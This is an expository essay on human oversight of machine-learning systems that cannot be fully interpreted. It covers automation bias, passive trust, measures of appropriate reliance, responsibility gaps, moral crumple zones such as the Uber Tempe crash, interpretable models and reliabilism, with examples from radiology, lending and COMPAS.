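# Human oversight of machine-learning systems that cannot be fully interpreted, and the risk of passive trust

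## Opaque models and what an overseer has to do

Human oversight means that a person monitors an automated system and has the knowledge and power to intervene, override it or stop it. Hospitals, banks and public agencies increasingly use machine learning, in which a computer derives its procedure from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many of these systems are deep neural networks, and neither their engineers nor their users can fully trace why a given input led to a given output. Somebody is still expected, by law and professional practice, to supervise the output and answer for it. This raises the questions of what that person can check without knowing the reasons for an output, and whether they check at all or simply accept it.

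*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology case in which a patient may have an acute haemorrhage in the head. A neural network analyses the CT scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist reviews this output, reads the images herself and quickly decides what to do.

Suppose the tool reports a 0.91 probability of a bleed. The radiologist can judge whether the highlighted region resembles fresh blood, compare it with the patient's symptoms and an earlier scan, or ask a colleague. She may also know from published tests how often the tool errs. But she cannot check why the figure is 0.91 rather than 0.4, because the highlight shows only a location. The network may have responded to blood, to a calcification that looks like blood, or to a quirk of the scanner that happened to accompany bleeds in the training data. When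 the tool raises no flag, she has even less to go on, because the output looks the same whether there is no bleed or the network missed one.

### Why the weights do not give reasons

A deep network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The pixels of the scan enter as numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer outputs the probability.

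At the start of training, the weights are random, so the output is useless. The training program runs the network on scans that doctors have already labelled and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In this method, called gradient descent, the new weights are *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is the list of its slopes (one for each weight) and *η* is a small step size. The program repeats this step many thousands of times, often on millions of weights, and engineers then test the network on scans that were not used in training.

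Nobody writes down what blood looks like. Engineers choose the data, the layout of the layers and the loss, and then examine the trained network. *The Opacity of Descent*, a philosophical paper on optimisation, argues that this is a structural condition, in that nobody can foresee what kind of solution gradient descent will find and people understand the learned features only afterwards. One of its examples is "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, under the same procedure, begins to get new ones right. It is unclear whether better theory could remove this ignorance, but the answer makes little difference to the radiologist, whose tool came without an account of what it had learned.

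An engineer with full access to a network's weights can recompute any output exactly, change any weight and watch the effect, but that access alone doesn't explain what the output was based on. In a risk score that a doctor drew up by hand, with two points for age over 65 and three for a blood-thinning drug, each number refers to something that another doctor can name and dispute. A weight deep inside a network multiplies a quantity that depends on thousands of pixels, and usually no medical term corresponds to that quantity. Repeating ten million multiplications reproduces the 0.91 but doesn't show the radiologist whether it was based on the blood or on the scanner. She has good reason to care, because a network that relies on the scanner may fail at the next hospital. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs, and the word is also used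 for research aimed at increasing it.

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity that public debate had conflated. A company or agency may keep its system secret, the people concerned may lack the technical training to read it, or the system may compute in very many dimensions at once, in a way that doesn't match how people reason. A court order or an audit can lift secrecy, and teaching or a hired expert can make up for missing training, but neither removes the mismatch. A radiologist with a doctorate in machine learning and a complete copy of the weights would still be unable to follow how the model gets from a scan to a score. This section is about that third kind of opacity, although a hospital with a secretive supplier faces the other two as well.

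### The overseer's tasks and what they require

An overseer is the person charged with human oversight, such as a clinician, an official, a developer or a rater who scores a model's outputs. Gaube and colleagues stress that an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it. The overseer has to notice that an output may be wrong, judge whether it is, and then intervene by correcting the output, halting the process or passing the case to someone else. She also has to answer for the result. Judging and intervening both depend on noticing, because her authority doesn't help with an error she never suspected.

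What makes such a person effective? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the reduction of risk as the purpose and arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant change to the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this condition, and so does a workplace that ignores her objections by default.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would bring about.
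- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and carry it through. A job of watching self-driving vehicles that is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders takes this away.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings of applicants of colour may meet every other condition.

In Sterz and colleagues' overview of what helps and hinders oversight, the understandability of a system affects only the overseer's epistemic access. An override button works as well on an opaque model as on a transparent one. They also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If opacity takes away the knowledge an overseer needed, it also takes away part of the ground for blaming her, which is uncomfortable because she has a duty to answer for the results.

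An overseer who cannot interpret an output may also hesitate to override it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, observes that operators may leave an output alone because they fear it will later prove correct or feel unqualified to challenge it. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar effect when an overseer must report every override. If she expects to have no good explanation for overriding an output, she may let it stand. A bare score of 0.91 gives her no reasoning to dispute, so she may not use the causal power she formally has.

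However, the condition requires sufficient knowledge rather than perfect knowledge. A skilled radiologist can catch a false flag without knowing how the network works, because she can read the scan herself. She cannot do this if the network detects a pattern that no human reader can see. Most positions on opaque systems therefore differ on how much of an overseer's knowledge must be about the model and how much can be about its output alone.

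### Three arrangements

Oversight covers several jobs that need quite different knowledge. In one arrangement, the overseer approves each decision, so no diagnosis enters the record until she signs it. In another, the system acts by itself, for instance by reordering a queue of scans, while a person monitors it and can intervene. In a third, someone such as a safety officer reviews the system's overall results over several months, looks for drift (a change in accuracy as patients or equipment change) and can have the tool retrained or withdrawn.

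A person who approves individual decisions needs evidence about the particular scan she is judging. A person who monitors a stream of decisions needs a signal for when to look, and if the system itself produces that signal, she depends on the system she is supposed to watch. Aggregate review requires true outcomes, such as later scans that settle whether there was a bleed, and enough cases to measure an error rate. Opacity hampers this kind of oversight least, because reviewers can measure errors without knowing the reasons for the system's decisions. They can also find that a tool fails one group of patients more than another, which no single case would show. However, aggregate review comes too late to help the patients the tool has already failed.

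Researchers disagree on whether aggregate review counts as oversight. Sterz and colleagues treat performance monitoring as an extra duty that an overseer may have, not as part of oversight itself. Gaube and colleagues include it as "systemic" oversight, alongside real-time oversight and a compliance layer in which an officer enforces regulations and contracts. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can then still stop an output before it takes effect. The broader definition seems more practical, because a hospital that relied on only one arrangement would miss errors that another could catch.

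### Automation bias and passive trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated tool's suggestion, or to assume nothing is wrong when it makes none, despite contrary evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. A radiologist makes an error of commission when she acts on the tool's flag even though the image shows a harmless calcification. She makes an error of omission when she misses a bleed visible on the scan because the tool didn't flag it.

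Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias is especially likely when a system works well, because overseers then have good reason to turn their attention to other tasks. Carelessness of character is therefore not the main cause. If nothing bad happens for some time, overseers may develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A good system thus reduces the vigilance needed to catch its rare failures. Opacity probably makes this worse, because overseers can't see the system's reasoning and notice something odd that might make them pay attention again.

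Passive trust means accepting the output of a system or checking tool from habit, without evidence that it deserves acceptance in the case at hand. A checking tool is any instrument that helps a person assess a model's outputs, training or inner workings. Passive trust need not end in error. If a radiologist signs fifty of a system's reports unread and all are correct, she has trusted passively each time, but nobody could tell from the results. Her signature gives people someone to blame but does nothing to check the reports. The EDPS holds that a decision has in effect become automated if the operator accepts an output primarily because an automated system produced it.

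People's reported trust in a system is a poor guide to whether they rely on it appropriately. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best course. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system when they should.

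### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when the advice is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice, especially where the person alone would have been right. Counting how often people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice is a flawed measure of appropriate reliance, because it credits people with relying on the tool well even when it only confirmed a right answer they already had.

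Schemmer and colleagues avoid this by asking for two decisions. The person answers alone, sees the advice and answers again. They then leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agreed, and compute two fractions from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's errors that right advice corrected. It divides the cases with a wrong first answer, right advice and a right final answer by all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice.
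- Relative self-reliance is the share of right answers that the person kept against wrong advice. It divides the cases with a right first answer, wrong advice and a right final answer by all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice.

Take an invented radiologist who reads 20 scans for bleeding, first alone and then with the tool.

| First answer | Tool's output | Final answer | Scans | What happened |
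|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 10 | the tool confirmed her |
| wrong | right | right | 3 | the tool corrected her |
| wrong | right | wrong | 1 | she kept her own error |
| right | wrong | right | 2 | she withstood wrong advice |
| right | wrong | wrong | 3 | the tool misled her |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 | both erred |

The tool gave right advice on four scans that she had first answered wrongly, and she corrected three, so her relative AI reliance is 3/4, or 0.75. It gave wrong advice on five scans that she had first answered correctly, and she kept her answer on two, so her relative self-reliance is 2/5, or 0.40. Her accuracy doesn't show this difference, because she corrected three errors but made three new ones, leaving her right on 15 scans both alone and with the tool. Agreement with correct advice, the obvious measure, overstates how well she used the tool. She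 ended in agreement on 13 of the 14 scans where it was right, but her first answer was already right on ten of those.

Neither fraction means much without the other. An overseer who always adopts the tool's answer scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and one who always ignores the tool scores the reverse. On a yes-or-no question, someone who switches to the tool's answer in a fixed share *p* of disagreements, whether or not the tool is right, will on average score *p* and 1 − *p*. A sum of about 1 therefore indicates no ability to tell good advice from bad. The invented radiologist's scores add up to 1.15, which is slightly better. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The group that saw advice without explanations scored 0.30 and 0.72, so its members switched to the tool's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it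 was right.

A perfect score on both counts may be unattainable. Schemmer and colleagues note that people can learn to spot systematic errors but cannot spot random ones. If all of a tool's errors were random, the most accurate policy would be to rely entirely on either the person or the tool, whichever is better on average. An overseer of an opaque model often does not know which kind of error she faces. Schemmer and colleagues' own yes-or-no test of appropriate reliance is whether the person and the tool together do better than either alone. The radiologist fails this test because she gets 15 answers right with the tool, the same number she gets alone, while the tool alone gets 14.

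Both fractions also require a first answer, which the radiologist may never give in ordinary work. If the flag appears with the scan, nobody knows what she would have said without the flag. Asking her for a first answer may also change her behaviour, because she has to think before she sees the output, so people in experiments of this design may be more attentive than they usually are.

The same gap exists with checking tools. In the radiology case of Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses using software that flags possible mistakes. If she opens only the flagged files, she forms no judgement about the rest, so the hospital has no data from which to compute either fraction. To learn whether she is right to accept the unflagged diagnoses, the hospital would have to give her a sample of those scans to read.

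## The view that accountability requires understanding the model

If a radiologist and the model she uses both miss a bleed and the patient dies, the family will want to know why it happened and who is to blame. On one view, nobody can answer them properly unless someone understood what the model was doing. On this view, the accountable person must be able to explain the decision, not just sign off on it, and it must be fair to blame her if her explanation is a bad one.

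### A harm with nobody to blame

Much of this view rests on an argument about learning machines that Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, put forward well before deep networks were common. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual states what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results as long as it does that, and the manufacturer answers if it does something else.
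3. With a learning machine, it may be that nobody does. Its behaviour comes from examples and from the surroundings in which it works, so neither the programmer nor the operator can predict or prevent a particular error.
4. Some harms will therefore have nobody whom it is fair to blame.

A responsibility gap is a harm of this kind for which nobody had enough knowledge or control to be fairly blamed. Matthias uses a candle to illustrate the ordinary case, in which someone can be. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

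His example of a learning machine is an office-tower lift that adapts to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but it could not have foreseen or prevented this wait. With a conventional program, the programmer wrote every line, so any fault was his and he could find it. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to learn, and its makers have to permit them.

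Matthias also argues that good statistics, such as 97% of lifts running within 1% of their best performance, do not rule out errors and so do not help to decide who is responsible when one occurs. He therefore disagrees with those who think that tested reliability can replace understanding.

He also does not think that a human overseer closes the gap. His example is a system that detects lung-cancer cells, meant for remote areas without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were there to verify every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. He adds that supervision fails wherever a machine has better information than its operator or works too fast for her to follow. The radiologist is better placed to supervise, as long as she can judge the scan herself.

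The third premise is the most open to doubt. The lift keeps learning while people ride in it, but a hospital can buy a network whose weights no longer change. Testers can then study the exact system that the radiologist will use, so they can predict its errors better than Matthias allows, even if they can't read the weights. Harms that are nobody's fault are also not new. If a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician on Earth, and society bears the cost. Matthias accepts this but worries that such cases will multiply as people hand more tasks to learning machines, until they undermine the general rule that someone is responsible for a harm.

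### Tracking and tracing

However, somebody chose to install the lift, and a person can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is to blame because he decided to drink when he knew he would drive. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends this idea to groups of people and the machines they design and use. The paper is mainly about autonomous weapons, but its account is also meant to cover systems such as self-driving cars. The account sets two conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control.

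The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in a situation and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if those facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It seemed to make no mistakes, but it had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It was tracking the wrong property and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

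The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably blame her for those effects.

Suppose a bank manager is asked to approve a neural network for deciding on loans. The supplier tells her that it predicted repayment correctly in 94 of 100 past cases. She approves it, although nobody can tell her what it relies on.

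The bank's legitimate reason for refusing a loan is that the applicant is unlikely to repay it. The network may respond to evidence of that, or to something that merely accompanied default in the old records, such as a postcode. The figure of 94 is compatible with both, just as the wolf classifier's good results were. The network might satisfy the tracking condition by luck, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that its responsiveness be demonstrable, and the manager cannot demonstrate it. She would not necessarily need to read the weights to do so, since testers could change only the postcode on an application and see whether the output changes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept probabilistic systems, provided they respond reliably enough for the purpose. Tracking therefore requires much more evidence than the manager has, but not necessarily an account of the model's inner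 workings.

She meets the moral half of the tracing condition, because she knows that people will hold her responsible for what she signed. She fails the knowledge half, because she can't tell from a single accuracy figure which applicants the network is likely to misjudge. The supplier's engineers may know this well but assume that the bank is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard such a split between knowledge and a sense of responsibility as a responsibility gap, even if nobody meant to misuse the system.

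The applicant might still blame the manager for signing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result, because he knew that the method was random. The manager likewise knew that she was relying on something she didn't understand, though unlike the coin-tosser she didn't know the odds. It seems fair to call her approval reckless, which answers part of Matthias's argument. But this criticism applies to her decision to adopt the model and doesn't explain why this particular applicant was refused.

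The supplier may be partly at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users must check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. A supplier that sells an opaque model and gives the bank no way to test it has failed in this duty.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Matthias's argument is about who deserves blame, but in practice people usually find someone to blame whether or not that person deserves it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when she takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which she had only limited control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the human operator's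 expense.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, letting cooling water drain out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted.

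Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse, but she objects that attention shifted to them and away from the designers of the control room and the managers, who had tolerated weeks of trouble with the same pipe. The operators acted on wrong information because the plant provided nothing better. Engineers could have fixed that by adding another gauge, but there may be no equivalent gauge for someone overseeing an opaque model.

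Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed no dose. Elish notes that investigators had spent months studying the causes by the time the public learned of the accidents, and that blame fell on the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when reporters and officials look for a cause before anyone has examined the system.

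The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, was such an accident. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. A backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the radar had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Fortune's (2019) report on the NTSB's findings, the software first classified her as a vehicle, changed its classification several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Fortune also reported that Uber had switched off the automatic emergency braking to avoid erratic behaviour and relied on the driver to intervene.

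Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who reviewed the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

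Elish treats the case as a likely moral crumple zone, but it fits her description only in part, because Vasquez could have braked. The authorities said she was watching a television show on a phone, while her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program. The NTSB concluded that her failure to watch the road was the main cause, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Bus & Motorcoach News reported that the NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency or taken effective measures against it. Sterz and colleagues would say that such a job wears away an overseer's self-control. Vasquez was partly to blame, but only she faced criminal charges for a failure to which Uber had contributed.

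The Tempe crash is weaker evidence than it first appears for the claim that accountability requires understanding the model. Investigators could identify and briefly explain the design fault, a missing allowance for jaywalkers, without deciphering a network's weights. That explanation was available before Vasquez was charged, but it did not lead to a charge against the company. Understanding may be necessary for assigning blame fairly, but it does not ensure a fair result.

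### Using models that people can read

If nobody can fairly answer for an unreadable model, organisations could stop using such models when the stakes are high. Matthias thought this unrealistic because he believed that simple, verifiable algorithms could not handle tasks such as medical diagnosis or traffic control. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin challenged the assumption that models people can understand are usually less accurate. She proposed building models that are interpretable by construction, meaning that the calculation behind each decision is simple enough for a person to follow. TechTalks' *The dangers of trusting black-box machine learning* explains her proposal with long quotations.

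Rudin distinguishes this from the more common practice of keeping the opaque model and building a second one to explain it. The second model may match the first model's outputs but calculate them in a completely different way. For an image classifier, the explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the output. Like the highlight on the radiologist's scan, the map shows only a location. TechTalks reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog, and the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

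An explanation of this kind is a tool for checking the model, but Rudin points out that it leaves people with two systems to troubleshoot instead of one. An overseer who accepts a plausible explanation without testing it is still trusting passively, though she now trusts the explainer rather than the model.

Her argument is easiest to see in criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A rule list can do the same job with a few if-then rules, checked in order, where the first rule that fits the defendant gives the prediction. The cut-offs in the list below are invented.

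| | Short rule list | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Method | If the person has more than three earlier arrests, predict rearrest. Otherwise, if the person is under 21 and has at least one earlier arrest, predict rearrest. Otherwise, predict no rearrest. | A proprietary formula turns a questionnaire and the person's record into a score from 1 to 10. |
| What a judge can see | which rule decided the case | the score |
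| What a defendant can dispute | the facts in that rule, or the rule itself | the facts in the record, without knowing how much each one counted |

Suppose a defendant is 20 and his record shows one earlier arrest, so the list predicts rearrest under its second rule. If that arrest belongs to another man with the same name, anyone in the courtroom can work out that correcting the record changes the prediction. If the defendant instead has a COMPAS score of 7, he can point to the same mistake, but neither he nor the judge can tell whether it raised the score by three points or not at all.

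Rudin claims that a list of about this length can predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. She also holds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables with columns for things like age, income or number of arrests. An interpretable model may even end up more accurate, because analysts can find and fix its mistakes. The complexity of COMPAS may also bring little benefit. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, cites an analysis by Dressel and Farid that suggested COMPAS was no fairer or more accurate than human judgement.

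COMPAS is an easy case for this argument, though, because much of its opacity comes from commercial secrecy, one of the kinds Burrell distinguishes, and a court order can lift that. The comparison is a strong reason not to buy a secret score when a public list does as well. It is weaker evidence about a deep network that people still can't interpret after its owner has published every weight.

The claim of equal accuracy also depends on inputs that are meaningful individually, and pixels are not. A rule such as "if pixel 40,312 is brighter than 0.6, report a bleed" would be explicit, but a radiologist would learn nothing from it. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, so a short list of rules about single words loses most of what a sentence conveys. Rudin points to image networks that show their reasoning through recognisable features instead of highlighted pixels. This design is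 promising, but it doesn't establish that such networks are as accurate as opaque ones across medical imaging. The most capable language models are large neural networks, and nobody has shown that an interpretable model can do the same work equally well. For these systems, the view depends on whether researchers learn to interpret large networks.

For now, a hospital that insists on sound reasoning from a model may have to do without some correct diagnoses. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (Barot, 2024) describes a test by Jin and colleagues of a model that diagnosed clinical cases from medical images. Its final diagnoses were highly accurate, sometimes more so than those of physicians, but it often misinterpreted the images and gave flawed reasoning for a correct diagnosis.

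Rudin's proposed regulation would forbid companies to deploy an opaque model where an interpretable one can do the same task, but would allow opaque models where there is no such alternative. A milder version would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, so that others could judge whether the opacity was justified. Both versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the opaque model, but neither implies that accountability is impossible without understanding the model.

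Von Eschenbach takes a stricter position, arguing that trust requires transparency and that current methods for explaining black-box models still leave most observers unable to follow the model. He proposes increasing trust in the AI by making the wider system of people, institutions and technology around it more trustworthy. This is a sensible aim for a hospital, where patients already rely on doctors and inspectors whose work they can't follow. But somebody within that system still has to check the model, and if everyone assumes that someone else has done it, the patients' trust is as passive as before.

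### Liability without understanding

Companies often have to pay for harm caused by things that nobody in the company understood. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves note that some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple form of causal control. One is strict liability, under which a firm pays whether or not it was at fault. Criminal responsibility usually requires more, including knowledge and intention. After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with the victim's family, although it faced no criminal charge. Compensation is therefore possible even when there is a gap in blame.

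This is a serious objection to Matthias, who mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. His warning that the gap threatens the foundation of legal liability seems overstated, since lawmakers can hold whoever sells or uses a machine liable. A firm that expects to pay for every error also has a reason to test its model thoroughly, whether or not its engineers can interpret it.

Defenders of the view can reply that people are owed more than compensation. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refused may get money and still not know whether her postcode was the reason. Unless somebody finds out, the bank may refuse the next applicant on the same ground. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly value tracing because it puts people in place who are able and motivated to prevent harm, and not just because it identifies someone to blame afterwards. A company that treats payouts as a running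 cost may never appoint such people.

It also matters who is liable for errors. Rudin objects that the companies that profit from opaque models are not necessarily responsible for the quality of individual predictions. Barot, writing for the French data protection authority's research laboratory, concludes that the organisations that design and deploy a system must share responsibility. Otherwise, she warns, giving overseers more discretion may simply increase their personal exposure. A rule that held only the radiologist liable would make her a moral crumple zone by law.

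The reply is convincing about blame and about the explanation owed to an individual. It is less convincing about prevention, because an organisation can sometimes act on measured errors without understanding the model.

### People are opaque too

Doctors can't trace the path from a scan to their own judgement either, and their patients know even less about it. Matthias concedes in a note that nobody can look into another person's head, and that people devised examinations and psychological tests to get around this. If hospitals let a doctor practise because she passed her exams and has a good record, demanding more of a network looks like a double standard.

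One reply is that exams rely on what people have in common. An examiner who asks a student to identify twenty animals can assume that the student is looking at the animals and not at the snow around them, since people learn to see in broadly similar ways. The examiner cannot assume this of a network, so the same test result is weaker evidence of competence. This is a difference of degree, however, because people also pick up misleading cues, and more varied tests could partly make up for the missing assumption.

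A better reply is that a person can be questioned about a decision afterwards. If a colleague asks the radiologist why she reported a bleed, she might point to a bright crescent along the inside of the skull. This may not be the full cause of her judgement, and she may be mistaken about what persuaded her. But she has made a claim that others can check against the scan, and if she is wrong, she can be ashamed of it and read the next scan differently. A bare score offers nothing comparable, and Barot observes that in most cases an overseer would have to repeat the inference behind a numerical score to assess it well enough to propose another.

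The objection defeats the demand that somebody follow every step from input to output, because no human expert could do this for her own decisions. Accountability can still require reasons that another person can check. A rule list provides those reasons directly. With an opaque tool, the radiologist has to read the scan herself and give reasons based on it.

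## The view that tested reliability can stand in for understanding

A radiologist who does not know why a tool reported a bleed may still have good reason to believe the report. If the tool was right on thousands of similar scans, that record is evidence, just as a thermometer's record is evidence for someone who knows no physics. Those who think tested reliability can replace understanding hold that a good enough record justifies relying on the output, but it is difficult to say what makes a record good enough.

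### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has long relied on treatments that work without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although it is still uncertain why it works. They prescribed these drugs because patients who took them got better. A randomised trial provides much stronger evidence of this kind. Researchers assign patients at random to a treatment or a comparison, so they can conclude that a large difference in outcomes is probably due to the treatment without a theory of how it works.

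London also points out that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved this theory. Researchers also tested high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because more of those taking the supplements developed lung cancer and died than in the comparison group. London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it will leave some patients undiagnosed.

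London would allow a model only for the specific task on which testers have validated it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. One of his examples is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. The researchers preferred a more transparent model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network was right about who would die under normal care, though it was the wrong tool for deciding who needed that care. This is fair, but a high test score from the same hospitals would not have revealed the mismatch, so somebody had to think about what the data meant.

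The analogy with drug trials also calls for more than accuracy testing. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, whereas an accuracy test only measures whether a model's answers match the labels. An equivalent trial would compare patients whose doctors used the tool with patients whose doctors did not. London wants such trials before deployment.

### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed a general theory of when people may believe the results of a computation they cannot follow. They wrote about computer simulations, which run through far more steps than a person could check. They start from reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes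 it likely that the next cup will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

Computational reliabilism applies this to computers. A person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computation produced it, even if she cannot inspect the steps. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a computation is reliable:

- Verification and validation: verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
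- Robustness analysis: researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy closely agreed on when it would peak, although one put the share of people affected 5% to 10% higher.
- A history of success and failure: engineers know from earlier projects which techniques have worked and where.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge whether the assumptions are sound and whether the results fall within a plausible range.

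Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement rather weak on its own and verification and validation stronger, but they offer no scale for combining their four sources of reliability. Two hospitals could therefore assess the same tool and reach opposite conclusions. Verification also establishes less about a neural network than about a simulation. It can confirm that the training program ran correctly, but nobody has written a definition of a bleed to check the weights against, so the case for reliability depends mostly on validation.

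Goldman's theory is awkward for oversight because it can count passive trust as justified belief. It doesn't require a person to know that the process is reliable, so a radiologist who accepts every output from habit would be justified as long as the tool happened to be reliable. Durán and Formanek avoid this by requiring people to give reasons for trusting the methods used to show that a computation is reliable. Those methods may need to be justified in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. In a hospital, it often ends with a buyer reading a test report, and a buyer who never asks who chose and labelled the scans is trusting the test passively.

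In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma apply the theory to medicine. They imagine an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses and argue that its reliability justifies staff in believing a dose is right. Like Rudin, they object that using a second program to explain the first only gives people another system to check. This objection doesn't apply to the directly readable models Rudin recommends in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

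Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief settles what to do. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Even with this prediction, two doctors who both want to keep the baby safe could act differently. One might give antibiotics at once, while the other might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

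### Holding designers to a purpose

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and asks what people want it for. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises her answers for three possible purposes. If people want to justify believing an output, the model's reliability already provides a justification. If they want to detect discrimination, they can compare outcomes across groups. If they want to reconcile an output with their own judgement, Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features the model considered.

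The argument about discrimination has good support. ProPublica, a news organisation, audited the COMPAS risk score and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. It did not need to understand the formula to do this. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, adds that this gap follows mathematically from different arrest rates and the requirement that a score mean the same risk for everyone. An audit can therefore reveal a disparity, but people still have to decide which kind of fairness they want. Krishnan's suggestion about reconciliation is weaker. Buijsman points to experiments in which showing people how much each feature mattered helped little or not at all.

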